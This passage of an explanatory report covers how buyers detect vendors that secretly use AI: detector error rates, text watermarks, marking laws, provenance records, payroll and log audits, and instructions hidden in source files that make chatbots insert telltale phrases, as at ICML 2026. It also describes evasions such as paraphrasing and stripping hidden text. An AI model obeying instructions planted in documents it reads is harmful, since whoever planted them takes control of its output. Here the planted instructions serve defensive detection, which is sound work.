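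The buyer can reduce the risk by measuring the detector's errors on the vendor's own work. Summaries written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are ideal if they use the same template. If the detector flags 4.5% of those, the buyer should expect about 22 flags in 500 summaries from an honest vendor and raise its alarm level to around 40. The vendor in the 30% example would still far exceed that, with about 136 flags. A vendor without old work could have its clerks write some summaries under supervision.

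A second detector helps if it works differently from the first. Visokay and colleagues ran the free Pangram and Binoculars, which measures how predictable text is, on 1.77 million English pages from before 2022. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of the pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance if each flagged pages independently of the other. A buyer that acts only when two such detectors agree will make far fewer false accusations, but it will also miss more AI text. Two detectors from the same developer are less useful because they tend to miss the same AI texts.

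A detector's misses can also cluster, because a vendor that automates its summaries will probably use one model and one set of instructions for all of them, so a disguise that works once may work every time. An average detection rate of 80% could mean that the detector catches nearly everything from four vendors and almost nothing from a fifth. A clean result is therefore only weak evidence that a vendor didn't use AI, though an unexplained excess of flags is strong evidence that it did.

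### Second-language writers

Many outsourced workers write English as a second language, and early detectors often mistook such writing for AI output. In 2023 Weixin Liang and four colleagues tested seven detectors on essays for the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students. The detectors wrongly classed more than half as AI-generated but were almost always right about essays by American eighth-graders, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that one detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays. The detectors probably flagged these essays because people with smaller vocabularies use common words more often, which makes their writing more predictable. When the researchers simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the detectors flagged more of those too.

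The best commercial detectors have improved. Isley and colleagues found no sign that false positives were more common among international applicants or those who had taken an English test. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) reports that Pangram's May 2026 release produces fewer false positives on non-native English than earlier versions.

Free detectors vary widely in how often they mistake human writing for AI. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 of them on academic manuscripts that non-native writers had sent to an editing company between 2018 and 2022. One detector flagged every manuscript, so a buyer who relied on it could wrongly accuse every honest vendor. Two well-known classifiers flagged around 90%, and Binoculars flagged almost none. After a professional editor had corrected the English, one detector's false positive rate rose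 from about 25% to 32%, while another's fell. The study had no comparison group of native speakers, so it doesn't show that the detectors are biased against non-native writers.

Other groups may be at risk too. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) found that a detector from 2019 flagged 1.9% of Reddit posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of other posts. The difference is small, and the detector is very old. The paper also cites a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork.

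A student whose work is flagged can appeal to the school, but a clerk two contracts away from the insurer may be dismissed without ever seeing the flagged summary, because dismissing someone is the vendor's easiest response to a complaint. This is a reason to use flags to start an inquiry, and to wait for other evidence before deciding about payment.

### Edited drafts

Detectors are less reliable on text that people and AI produced together, which is what a careful vendor would deliver. Desai and colleagues tested models on texts in which a person supplied the ideas and AI wrote or polished the prose. The best models detected the AI prose in 77 to 81% of these texts, compared with 96 to 99% of fully AI-written ones. The lightest set of edits changed a median of only 2% of the words.

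When a person rewrites a chatbot's ideas in their own words, detectors correctly classify the prose as human. Claude Fable 5.2 still attributed the ideas to AI in 98% of such texts, but other leading commercial models did so in only 30 to 80%. Those texts were stories, which require a writer to invent things. A claim summary takes its content from the file, so it may contain few ideas that a model could recognise as AI-generated.

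A buyer can catch more work that combines human and AI writing by also counting "mixed" verdicts, but this causes more false alarms. On essays from before ChatGPT, Pangram's plain "AI" verdict was wrong for at most 0.1%. Including "mixed" verdicts raised the false-alarm rate to between 1.4% and 2.8%. At that rate, an honest vendor would get 7 to 14 flags in a sample of 500.

A detector can help enforce a contract only if the contract restricts what the detector measures. Pangram 4.1 does not flag AI editing below a certain level, so it would miss some breaches of a total ban. If the contract allows grammar software, the detector might correctly flag AI use by a clerk who relies heavily on that software, even though the clerk has not breached the contract. If the contract requires only that a person review each summary, a detector can't help because it does not detect whether anybody read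 the file.

### Translation, code and calls

A detector will be of little use to a hospital that suspects its translation agency of sending unreviewed machine output. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports that Pangram 4.1's documentation lists AI translations as outside its scope. Detectors are also weaker in languages other than English. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 caught 71% of AI texts in a multilingual test set, and the free version caught 36%. The AI texts in that set came from 2023 models, and the set left out major languages such as Spanish and French.

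Program code offers a detector fewer clues than prose does, because the rules of the programming language dictate much of the wording and formatting tools make everyone's layout look alike. Jabarian and Imas, Epoch AI, and Desai and colleagues all tested only prose, so their low error rates are not evidence of how well detectors work on code.

The buyer could run a detector on the transcript of a live call, but most turns in a conversation are short. Jabarian and Imas found that detectors made more mistakes on passages of under 50 words, with Pangram wrongly flagging up to 2.5% in one category. Separate software can recognise synthetic voices, but it wouldn't catch a human agent who reads out a chatbot's replies.

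### Labels

Companies also pay vendors to label data, for example by marking online comments as toxic or harmless. These labels have no writing style for a detector to analyze. The buyer often has no correct answers to check them against either, because it is paying for human opinions.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for such work based on how workers agree with each other. Two people who read the same comment will often notice the same thing, such as a joke that a chatbot mistakes for an insult. Workers who copy from a chatbot agree with others only as far as the chatbot does. The buyer therefore has a chatbot label the comments too, and looks for agreement between workers that the chatbot's labels can't explain.

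Suppose a buyer's chatbot labels 100 comments toxic. Ana reads them and marks 70 as toxic and 30 as harmless. Ben copies the same chatbot's answers, so he marks all 100 as toxic and agrees with Ana on 70% of them. They also agree 70% of the time when the buyer compares his answer on one comment with hers on a different one, so their agreement doesn't depend on what the comments say. Ben's score is the difference between the two rates, which is zero. Carla reads the comments, also marks 70 as toxic, and agrees with Ana on 86. On mismatched comments, they would agree only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Her score is 0.28, which suggests that she and Ana both responded to the comments themselves.

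Zhang and colleagues tried this on two sets of real human labels. One covered 3,459 social media comments. In the other, people chose the better of two chatbot answers in 10,461 cases. The researchers replaced some of the workers with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or mostly gave the most common answer. The test scored a randomly chosen honest worker above a randomly chosen cheat between 85% and 94% of the time, depending on the task. Guessing would achieve 50%. Older methods did nearly as well on the social media comments but reached only 70% on the chatbot answers.

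That is too inaccurate to dismiss anyone over, though a buyer could use it to decide whose work to examine first. The cheating was also simple, and the method may not catch a worker who forms an opinion and then blends it with the chatbot's answer. It works best if the buyer's chatbot is the same model the cheats used, since models share habits that no single model fully reveals. It also needs questions where people notice something the AI doesn't. If the task is to say whether a photograph contains a dog, honest workers and chatbots will nearly all give the same answer, and everyone will score close to zero.

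The simulated chatbot users also made up at most a fifth of the workforce. If a vendor's manager orders the whole staff to copy from a chatbot, everyone's score will probably be low, and the buyer won't know whether the workers cheated or the questions were too easy. To find out, the buyer would have to pay people it trusts to label some of the same items.

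## Can watermarks, provenance records or hidden instructions reveal AI use?

A detector's result is a guess based on the style of the finished text. A buyer can get firmer evidence if someone prepares before the work is done. An AI company can build a hidden pattern into its model's word choices, a vendor can keep records of how its staff produced the work, and the buyer can hide instructions to chatbots in the files it sends out. A positive result from one of these methods can be far more convincing than a detector's flag, but a negative result means little because a vendor that knows about the method can usually evade it easily.

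### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, and at many steps several choices would do equally well. A watermark uses those choices to leave a pattern. Adobe summarises one of the first methods, from a 2023 paper by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues. Before each word, the software uses the preceding text to split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, then makes the green words slightly more likely. The split keeps changing, so a word may be green in one sentence and red in the next, and readers don't notice the pattern. Someone who knows the rule can detect it by rebuilding the lists and counting the green words.

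People don't know the lists, so they use green words only as often as chance predicts. If a text has T words, a share γ of the vocabulary is green at each step, and g of the words turn out to be green, the test is:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green words beyond what chance predicts. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. Suppose a claim summary has 200 words, half the vocabulary is green, and the checker finds 130 green words. Chance predicts 100, and the standard deviation is √50, or about 7.1, so z is about 4.2. Roughly one human-written summary in 70,000 would score that high.

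Short texts give much weaker results. If a 50-word note has the same 65% share of green words, z is only 2.1, and about one in 60 human-written notes would score at least that high. A buyer can pool notes, and twenty such notes together give a z of about 9.5. But the buyer should count each repeated phrase only once, because otherwise a stock phrase that happens to be green would be counted as new evidence every time a clerk used it.

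Replacing a word removes the watermark signal from that word and, if each split depends on the word before, from the next word too. If a clerk replaced a quarter of the words, scattered through the 200-word summary, the expected number of green words would fall from 130 to about 117 and z to about 2.4.

Claude uses a different method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the watermark leaves the odds of each candidate word unchanged. A secret key and the last few words replace the random number generator that would normally pick among the candidates. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look random, but anyone who knows pi can recognise them afterwards. The formula above doesn't apply exactly, but the evidence still gets stronger as the text gets longer.

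Claim summaries are hard for any of these methods because they are short and factual. If a patient had a knee replacement on 4 March, the model can't change "knee" or "4 March" without making the summary wrong, so those words can't carry a hidden signal. Program code has the same problem, except in its comments.

A translation by Claude carries Anthropic's watermark because Claude generates every word. Pangram's detector doesn't cover machine translation, so the watermark could help a hospital that suspects its agency of using it. But the American health rule allows machine translation if a qualified person reviews it, and the watermark can survive light correction, so the hospital still wouldn't know whether anyone had reviewed the text. A vendor can also run a watermarked text through a translation program that adds no watermark, which will probably remove the original pattern. CREATe,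 a university research centre, expects both Anthropic's and Google's watermarks to be less reliable in translated or heavily rewritten text.

Anthropic says that its mark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. If the contract allows AI editing, a positive result therefore doesn't prove a breach, and the same is true of a detector's flag. The mark also contains no information about the customer, so it can't show whether the manager or a single clerk used the model.

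### Who marks text, and where

Only a company that controls how a model runs can watermark its text, and normally only someone with that company's key can test for the watermark. A vendor can therefore avoid watermarks by choosing a model that doesn't add them, and many such models were still available in late 2026.

Google already marks most of its AI-generated text, according to Information Age. A reply on Google's developer forum, in *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking*, confirms that this includes text from its programming interface (API). Anthropic said in August that future Claude models would carry its mark and that it would add the mark to older ones over the following months. It planned to apply the mark worldwide at first because it had no durable way to limit it to one region. InfoQ (2026) reports that the mark covers the website, the API and partner companies'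 cloud services.

OpenAI took a narrower approach. In October it announced a watermark for text from ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in the EU, and an opt-in for companies that use its programming interface, according to *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026). OpenAI found in its own tests that editing can weaken the mark. If the American insurer in the earlier example uses a vendor outside the EU, the vendor's clerks can paste claim files into ChatGPT and get unmarked summaries without trying to evade detection.

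A vendor can avoid watermarks even more easily by running a model that anyone can download on its own computers. Companies that host such models for customers may add watermarks, but each may use its own key. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies offering the same open model, so that someone checking a text would have to ask all of them.

### What the marking laws require

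These watermarks exist mainly because Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires AI-generated content to be marked. New systems have had to comply since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance.

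Gleiss Lutz's *New EU Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains the code's terms. Signatories must put an imperceptible watermark in all AI-generated content, though the reliability standard is lower for texts under 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Many claim summaries would be that short. Signatories must also forbid users from removing the marks and offer a tool, normally free, that checks whether content came from their system. On request, the tool must provide a digitally signed result, which would help a buyer in a dispute. It must delete the submitted text immediately afterwards, which matters if the text describes someone's medical history.

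By 18 November, 103 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, had signed the part of the code for AI providers. DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI are not on the European Commission's list (2026). Article 50 still binds them if they offer their systems in the EU, but they would have to show compliance another way.

The tools for checking marks are less developed than the marks themselves. *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise their own output* (Byrne, 2026) reported on 2 December that big technology companies were struggling to let people check text. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher who proposed an early text watermark in 2022, was "disappointed" by the lack of effective public tools. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their tools work together. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media,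 they could use a shared system that sends each query to the right company, or put a public signpost in the content showing which tool to use. That would largely solve Hof's problem for the companies that take part.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week as Article 50, but it doesn't cover text. Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm, says the act covers images, video and audio from publicly accessible AI systems with more than a million monthly users, with penalties of $5,000 per violation per day. Indicator tested thirteen companies' checking tools after both laws began to apply and concluded that the tools needed improvement.

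China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, cover text. They require AI services to put visible labels on it and hidden labels in the metadata of files, the descriptive data stored alongside the content. They encourage watermarks but don't require them. A user can ask for a version without the visible label, and the service must then keep a log for at least six months. A vendor can easily delete a visible label, and can remove the hidden one by copying the text into a new document.

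These laws require AI companies to leave evidence, but customers have to look for it. They should probably check for marks, since checking should cost little and some vendors will be careless. But as long as unmarked models are easy to get, finding no marks will be weak evidence that a vendor didn't use AI.

### Signed records attached to files

For pictures and other files, AI companies also attach a signed record of origin. Most follow a standard called C2PA, after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The record, called a manifest, contains statements about the file, such as which program created it, when, and what edits followed. It also contains a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. The program's maker or another issuer signs the manifest with a cryptographic key. If someone later changes the file or the statements, the hash no longer matches, and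 software that reads the manifest can warn the user.

The signature proves who made the statements and that nobody has altered them since, but not that they are true. A studio with a valid signing certificate could sign a false statement that its designer drew a picture by hand.

Claude attaches provenance records to image files, and OpenAI attaches them to images its systems produce. If the freelancer in the bathroom redesign had delivered a picture with OpenAI's record still attached, the client could have identified it as AI-generated in seconds.

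A missing provenance record doesn't show whether AI was used. Most human work has no record because most programs don't create them, and an AI picture can lose its record when somebody takes a screenshot or sends it through an app that strips metadata. OpenAI also adds an invisible SynthID watermark to its images because the watermark can survive when the metadata doesn't. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so C2PA wouldn't help the insurer.

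A buyer can accept only files that come with a record of human work. Some cameras digitally sign their photographs, so a magazine could require signed originals from a photo agency. This shifts the burden of proof to the vendor, though a photographer could still use a signing camera to photograph an AI image on a screen.

### Records of the work itself

For written work, the nearest equivalent is a record of someone writing it. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* advises creators to document where and how they use AI. Such records could also protect a clerk whom a detector has wrongly flagged.

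| Record | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Edit history | A whole draft that appears at once | Text that a clerk retypes from a chatbot |
| Keystroke log | Pasting, and typing with hardly any pauses or corrections | Careful retyping, or software that imitates typing |
| Screen recording | A chatbot on the recorded computer | A chatbot on a phone beside it |
| Certificate that relies on a signature | Nothing by itself | Any deliberate lie |
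| Search of an AI company's stored outputs | Copied and lightly edited text | Text from other companies' models, or output that nobody kept |

A document's edit history, the simplest provenance record, can be ambiguous, as AdVon's was. A buyer can require clerks to write in a single program from the start, so that they can't explain pasted text by saying they wrote it in another program. Clerks would then have to retype a chatbot's answer to hide its use.

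If a contract requires edit histories, a vendor can produce them cheaply by having a clerk retype the AI's summaries. Suppose the $4 that the vendor in the earlier example spends on a human summary pays for 40 minutes of a clerk's time. Retyping 200 words at 40 words a minute takes five minutes and costs 50 cents. With 20 cents for the AI, each summary costs the vendor 70 cents, and its monthly gain from switching to AI falls from $38,000 to $33,000. The requirement would remove only about an eighth of the vendor's incentive to cheat.

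A keystroke log makes retyping AI text riskier, because people who compose a text pause and revise, while people who copy tend to type steadily. But a clerk can add a few false starts, and a program can imitate the pauses and revisions. An innocent clerk who drafts on paper first would also look suspicious.

Screen recording is the hardest of these to fake and the most intrusive. Recording 10,000 summaries a month at 40 minutes each would produce about 6,700 hours of video, so the buyer would have to watch a sample or have AI search for chatbot windows. The recordings would also contain every patient's file. Workers have reasons to object to this kind of monitoring, and they can evade it by using a chatbot on their phones.

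Who keeps the record probably matters more than what kind of record it is. If the vendor's manager ordered the substitution, the manager can also edit the vendor's logs. An insurer could instead require clerks to work on a remote desktop, a computer that the insurer runs and the clerks operate over the internet. The insurer could block chatbots and copying there and keep the log itself. To use a chatbot, a clerk would then have to photograph the file with a phone and retype the chatbot's answer, which would be slow for a long file, and the manager would have to organise this across the whole office.

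Human-authorship certificates are based on different kinds of evidence. The Authors Guild, an association of American writers, lets authors put a "Human Authored" mark on their books after they declare that a person wrote the text. The mark has the same weaknesses as any other attestation, although the Guild can take action against an author who misuses it. A certificate based on a typing record is stronger, but only as reliable as that record. Neither kind would let an insurer check whether the clerk had read the claim file.

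### Searching the AI company's own records

An AI company could also keep a copy of everything its model writes and let outsiders check whether a text matches. This method doesn't depend on a statistical pattern, so it can withstand rewriting better than a watermark. Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues proposed it in 2023 and tested it on a database of 15 million outputs. It recognised 80 to 97% of paraphrased texts and wrongly matched 1% of human ones. At that error rate, a sample of 500 summaries from an honest vendor would produce about five false matches, so the warnings about single detector flags apply here too.

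No large provider seems to offer such a search to the public. Under the EU code, companies may use logging to supplement watermarks, but not as their only method of marking.

The main objection is privacy. The provider would have to store what its model wrote for everyone, including medical questions, legal advice and private letters. Many business customers pay for a promise that the provider keeps nothing. Search results can also reveal secrets. For example, a newspaper that had obtained a minister's draft resignation letter could find out whether the minister had written it with a chatbot. The provider could reduce the danger by storing fingerprints instead of full texts and answering only yes or no, but fingerprints that can be matched to paraphrases must preserve some of the meaning.

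A match would also need a date, because the insurer's staff might have pasted an honest summary into a chatbot to correct the grammar. The database would then contain nearly the same text, and the clerk who wrote the summary could be wrongly accused of using AI.

### How a conference caught 506 reviewers

The best evidence that a planted signal can work comes from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a major AI research conference. Its reviewers resemble vendors in that they receive a file from the organiser and send back a written report on it. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes what the organisers did for the 2026 conference.

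ICML had two policies on using language models in peer review. Policy A banned them, apart from inadvertent use in tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review. The organisers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy, so everyone under Policy A had agreed not to use AI.

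The organisers then made a list of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. They hid an instruction in the PDF for any language model to include those two phrases in its review. If a reviewer uploaded the PDF to a chatbot and pasted in the answer, the review usually contained both phrases.

They found 795 such reviews by 506 reviewers under Policy A. That was about 1% of all reviews, including those under Policy B, so the rate among people who had promised not to use AI must have been higher. The organisers deleted the 795 reviews. They also removed the 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews, and deleted all their reviews.

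Many reviewers had to review papers in return for submitting their own. ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to the offenders, about 2% of submissions. It could do this at once because it already had the papers that the reviewers wanted accepted. A buyer that hasn't yet paid a vendor has similar leverage.

### Why the false alarms are so rare

A detector can be wrong about people because of how they write. The ICML test avoids this by choosing its phrases at random, independently of anything the reviewer does. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the test uses a single secret phrase, a human review containing k of the N phrases on the list has a k ÷ N chance of containing the secret one, whatever the reviewer's style or first language.

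With two secret phrases, a false match is much less likely. Suppose a reviewer writing unaided uses ten of ICML's 170,000 phrases. The chance that both secret phrases are among them is (10 × 9) ÷ (170,000 × 169,999), or about one in 320 million. If all of ICML's roughly 80,000 reviews were written unaided and each contained ten phrases from the list, the chance of even one false match would be about one in 4,000.

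The length of the list matters when there are so many reviews. In another design, the researchers told the chatbot to begin with a particular opening from a list of 1,200, such as "This paper explores the key aspect". If 10,000 honest reviewers all happened to use openings from that list, about eight would by chance use the one assigned to the paper they were reviewing.

The mathematics accounts only for coincidental matches. A reviewer might also notice the hidden text and quote it in a complaint, so a person at ICML checked every flagged review.

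### Why it caught only the careless

The organisers say that their method "may only catch some of the most egregious and careless uses". A reviewer could delete the hidden instruction or reword the chatbot's answer, and the chatbot could fail to follow the instruction. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed it more than 80% of the time. The method was public for almost the entire review period but still caught 506 people, which suggests that many of them hadn't heard of it or didn't check for it.

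Rao and colleagues had even higher success rates in their tests, which used models from 2024 and early 2025. When the instruction was in white text on a white page, chatbots included a made-up citation in 98.6% of reviews on average. More than 94% of marked reviews kept the mark after another model paraphrased them. For reviews of American science grant proposals, the success rate reached 89%. The lower figures in ICML's tests may reflect different phrases or newer models, so they don't prove that models have become more resistant. But AI companies train models to ignore instructions hidden in documents, because criminals use the same trick to steal data. If that training succeeds, the trap will become less effective.

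NeurIPS, another large AI conference, also used hidden instructions in 2026, and some reviewers found them. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, converts papers to Word files when reviewing, which can make hidden text visible. He initially rejected one paper because he thought its authors had hidden the instruction in order to cheat, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). Auer objected that the trap treats reviewers as suspects, and Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, replied that researchers at ICML had shown overwhelming support for it.

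Sara Atito of the University of Surrey saw the same instruction in all four NeurIPS papers she reviewed. If the organisers used the same phrases throughout, they lost much of the protection against false alarms. One of the phrases was "The claims of the paper", which plenty of people would write without being told to.

### What a buyer could do with its own files

The insurer in the earlier example also supplies the source files, so it could copy ICML's method. It wouldn't need help from the AI company or the intermediary, and the method could work on models with no watermark, including those a vendor runs on its own computers. The insurer could hide instructions in 500 of the month's 10,000 files, with each instruction asking for a different pair of harmless phrases.

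If a vendor used AI for all 500 summaries and took no precautions, and the model followed the hidden instructions 80% of the time, the insurer would find about 400 matches. Hidden phrases have a clearer advantage over a detector when a single clerk uses a chatbot for only 15 of the summaries (3%). A detector that caught 80% of AI summaries and wrongly flagged 0.5% of human ones would flag about 12 of those 15 and about two human ones, and the insurer couldn't tell them apart. Hidden phrases would also produce about 12 matches, but almost certainly none would be a coincidence.

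A vendor can evade hidden instructions far more easily than a reviewer can. Each of the 506 people at ICML had to think of the danger alone, but one technician can clean every file a vendor receives. Converting each page to an image and extracting the visible text removes white-on-white writing and takes little computer time. An intermediary might also remove it by accident when converting the files to another format. Hidden instructions are therefore likely to catch clerks who cheat at home and managers who improvise, but to miss a vendor that has built an automated system and expects to be tested.

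The insurer would also have to protect honest clerks. A clerk who copies a file into another program, or who is blind and uses a screen reader, might come across the instruction and follow it, thinking the client wanted those words. That clerk's work would match every time, and the calculation above would offer no protection. The instruction should therefore make clear that it is only for AI systems, and the insurer should ask the clerk for an explanation before making an accusation.

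A phrase that is harmless in a conference review might cause harm in a medical summary that a doctor relies on. The insurer could avoid the problem by hiding the instructions only in invented claim files and mixing these files with the real ones.

A hidden instruction needs a source file to carry it and a written answer to check. King Features gave its freelancer no file to summarise, so it had nowhere to hide an instruction, and neither does a company that buys phone support. A translation agency does receive a text, in which the buyer could hide an instruction to use a particular rare synonym. A data labeller returns only a choice from a short list, so a single match would mean little, but the buyer could hide an instruction to give a randomly chosen label on each of fifty items and count the matches.

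If a contract allows AI drafts but requires a person to check them, the insurer could also use a hidden instruction to test whether anyone does. The instruction would tell the AI to put a phrase in the vendor's draft so out of place that any attentive reader would delete it, such as a remark about the weather in the middle of a surgical history. If the remark is still in the delivered summary, the vendor will find it hard to argue that somebody read the draft.

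## Can audits of the vendor catch substitution?

A vendor that uses a chatbot saves money by paying for fewer hours of human work, and those missing hours are hard to hide from an auditor who can read its payroll. Because an audit examines the vendor's records and staff rather than the finished summaries, it can also work for translations, labels and other output that detectors can't judge, whichever AI model the vendor used. But the vendor keeps most of the records itself and often knows when the auditor is coming. The insurer also needs a contract that lets it audit the vendor, not just the intermediary.

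### What an auditor could examine

Ordinary supplier audits consist of document reviews, site tours and employee interviews, according to a Newswise report on research by Terry Taylor of the University of California, Berkeley. An auditor looking for hidden AI would use the same methods on different material.

Payroll and shift records show how many people the vendor paid and for how many hours. Access logs record who opened each claim file, when, and for how long. If a clerk opened a 40-page file for twenty seconds and submitted a summary a minute later, the clerk can't have read it. Turnaround times can reveal the same problem across a batch, for example if 300 summaries come back an hour after the files arrive.

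Software spending records are of limited use for detecting substitution. In the earlier example, AI for all 10,000 summaries costs the vendor about $2,000 a month and replaces $40,000 in wages. A manager can keep an expense that small off the vendor's books by putting it on a personal credit card or charging it to a sister company. AI spending that does appear on the books may be legitimate, for example because another customer allows AI.

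Clerks usually know whether they read the files. An auditor should interview them away from the office and without a manager, and can ask about a file that the clerk supposedly summarised the day before. If the whole office uses a chatbot and each clerk has a 10% chance of admitting it, twenty interviews have an 88% chance of producing at least one admission. That assumes the clerks decide independently. A manager could bring the chance close to zero by warning everyone that the contract and their jobs depend on denying it.

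The auditor can also have clerks redo part of the work under observation. Ten clerks might each summarise five files in a room without phones while the auditor times them. If they need 40 minutes a file but average 12 in the logs from an ordinary week, the vendor needs to explain the difference. Clerks who have never done the job will struggle with the template. Others may slow down on purpose, so the auditor should compare the observed times with those of other vendors.

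### Comparing hours with output

Hours-to-output reconciliation compares the hours a vendor paid for with the hours its output would have taken people. At 40 minutes each, 10,000 summaries a month take about 6,700 hours, which is the work of about 42 clerks at 160 hours each. If the vendor's payroll lists twelve clerks and 1,920 hours, each summary received 11.5 minutes of human time on average. If a typical file takes 25 minutes just to read, the clerks can't have read them all. The vendor has then broken a contract that requires people to read every file, even if the auditor never finds the chatbot.

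Partial substitution is much harder to catch this way. If honest clerks might need 30 to 50 minutes per summary, an honest vendor could report between 5,000 and 8,300 hours. A vendor that used AI for a quarter of the summaries would pay for 5,000 hours, which is within that range. Observing a sample helps because it narrows the estimate of the time each summary takes.

Reconciliation can also produce false accusations. In a health fraud case against the American pharmacy owner Annappareddy, investigators estimated losses of more than $13 million. They had double-counted data from two insurers, and auditors hired by the defence later found no shortage, according to the National Registry of Exonerations. An auditor who overlooks a night shift or a second office could similarly make an honest vendor look guilty of substitution.

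A dishonest vendor can keep double books, one set of records for itself and another for the auditor. Taylor points out that software exists to produce both. The vendor could add thirty invented clerks to the payroll so that the hours match the output. The auditor can check the names against bank transfers and tax filings, and ask to meet some of the clerks.

A vendor that sells the same hours twice is harder to catch. It could employ 42 clerks, put them to work for another customer, and show both customers the same genuine payroll. Each customer's audit would find enough hours for its own order. Only someone who could see all of the vendor's orders would notice the shortfall, and the vendor can refuse to disclose them on the ground that other customers' business is confidential.

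A vendor can defeat a search of its computers and invoices by keeping its AI accounts off the premises. But its payroll would still show too few hours of human work for what it delivered, so a careful vendor also has to falsify the payroll. That involves more people and documents than hiding the accounts, which gives the auditor more chances to find a mistake.

### What records showed in two radiology cases

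American prosecutors have used access logs to argue that a professional signed work without doing it. Rajashakher Reddy, a radiologist in Atlanta, ran a company that interpreted X-rays and other scans remotely for hospitals. Prosecutors said he had signed tens of thousands of reports without looking at the images, and that assistants who weren't doctors had drafted them.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Atlanta Radiologist Guilty of Fraudulently Passing Off Diagnoses Prepared by Non-Physician Employees* (2011) describes evidence at trial that Reddy had signed more than 70,000 reports in eight months, while computer records showed he had viewed images fewer than 5,900 times. Dozens of reports were signed in his name while he was on aeroplanes without internet access. A jury convicted him on 32 of 37 counts. The judge sentenced him to four and a half years in prison and ordered him to pay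 $919,000 in restitution, according to the department's *Atlanta Radiologist Sentenced to Prison* (2011).

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit vacated all of those convictions in *United States of America versus Rajashakher P. Reddy* (2013) and ordered a retrial, because the trial judge had wrongly excluded a defence expert. The court still called the government's circumstantial evidence "strong", but its opinion describes serious problems with the logs.

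The logs recorded images that doctors opened through the company's main server in Atlanta, but not those they opened through servers at client hospitals. Reddy argued that he had spent a lot of time working at one such hospital. Another of the company's radiologists who had worked there had only 64 logged views for about 7,077 reports, a far lower ratio than Reddy's. The company's IT director called the logs "junk". The logs showed Reddy viewing 26 images and signing 253 reports on 4 July 2007. An assistant who worked with him that day testified that 26 was "ridiculous", because Reddy had been giving him feedback on hundreds of reports.

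An auditor should therefore test a log on people whose work nobody doubts before using it against anyone else. The aeroplane evidence doesn't depend on a complete log, but it mainly shows that someone other than Reddy applied the signature, since he could in principle have read those scans before he boarded.

The excluded expert had re-examined 1,060 of the company's cases and agreed with the original report in 1,053. The appeals court thought a jury could infer from this that a radiologist had done the work, since less qualified assistants would probably have made more mistakes. The same defence would be much weaker for a vendor accused of using AI, because a good model can write accurate summaries without anyone reading the files.

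Witnesses also testified that after the government demanded the access records, Reddy had told employees to destroy them and fabricate new ones. The appeals court vacated that conviction too. An insurer can reduce the risk of such tampering by having the vendor's system send the insurer a copy of each log entry as it is made.

A later case against another Atlanta teleradiology company, The Radiology Group, ended in a settlement with admissions. The company hired contractors in India to draft reports, which radiologists in the United States were supposed to check against the images. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint-in-Intervention of the United States* alleges that one American radiologist signed more than 100,000 reports over about six years and often approved drafts on CT scans in under 30 seconds. In December 2017 he approved a report on an emergency patient's abdominal scan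 in under 16 seconds. A CT scan can contain from fifty to more than a thousand images.

The company had begun tracking review times that year and had described this radiologist's as "notably short". In October it told him to aim for "more realistic" times, but it kept using him. He could have met that request by leaving each scan open longer before signing.

The company and its chief executive agreed in 2024 to pay $3.1 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney Announces $3.1 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Radiology Company*. They admitted that the radiologist had repeatedly approved reports without reviewing the relevant images. The case began with two insiders, its former director of operations and a radiologist who had worked for it as a contractor. The timing records had been in the company's files since 2017, and an outside auditor with access could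 have found them there.

### How large the penalty has to be

A vendor that cares only about money will substitute AI if the saving exceeds the expected penalty. Economists have analysed law enforcement in these terms since Gary Becker's work on crime in 1968. Audits deter the vendor if:

p × d × F > G

Here p is the chance of an audit during the year, d is the chance that the audit catches the substitution, F is the penalty, and G is the year's saving. The vendor in the example saves $38,000 a month, or $456,000 a year. If an audit is certain each year (p = 1) and catches substitution 30% of the time (d = 0.3), the penalty must exceed $456,000 ÷ 0.3, or $1.52 million. That is about two and a half years of the vendor's revenue from the contract. The 30% is an illustration, since nobody seems to have measured how often audits catch hidden AI use.

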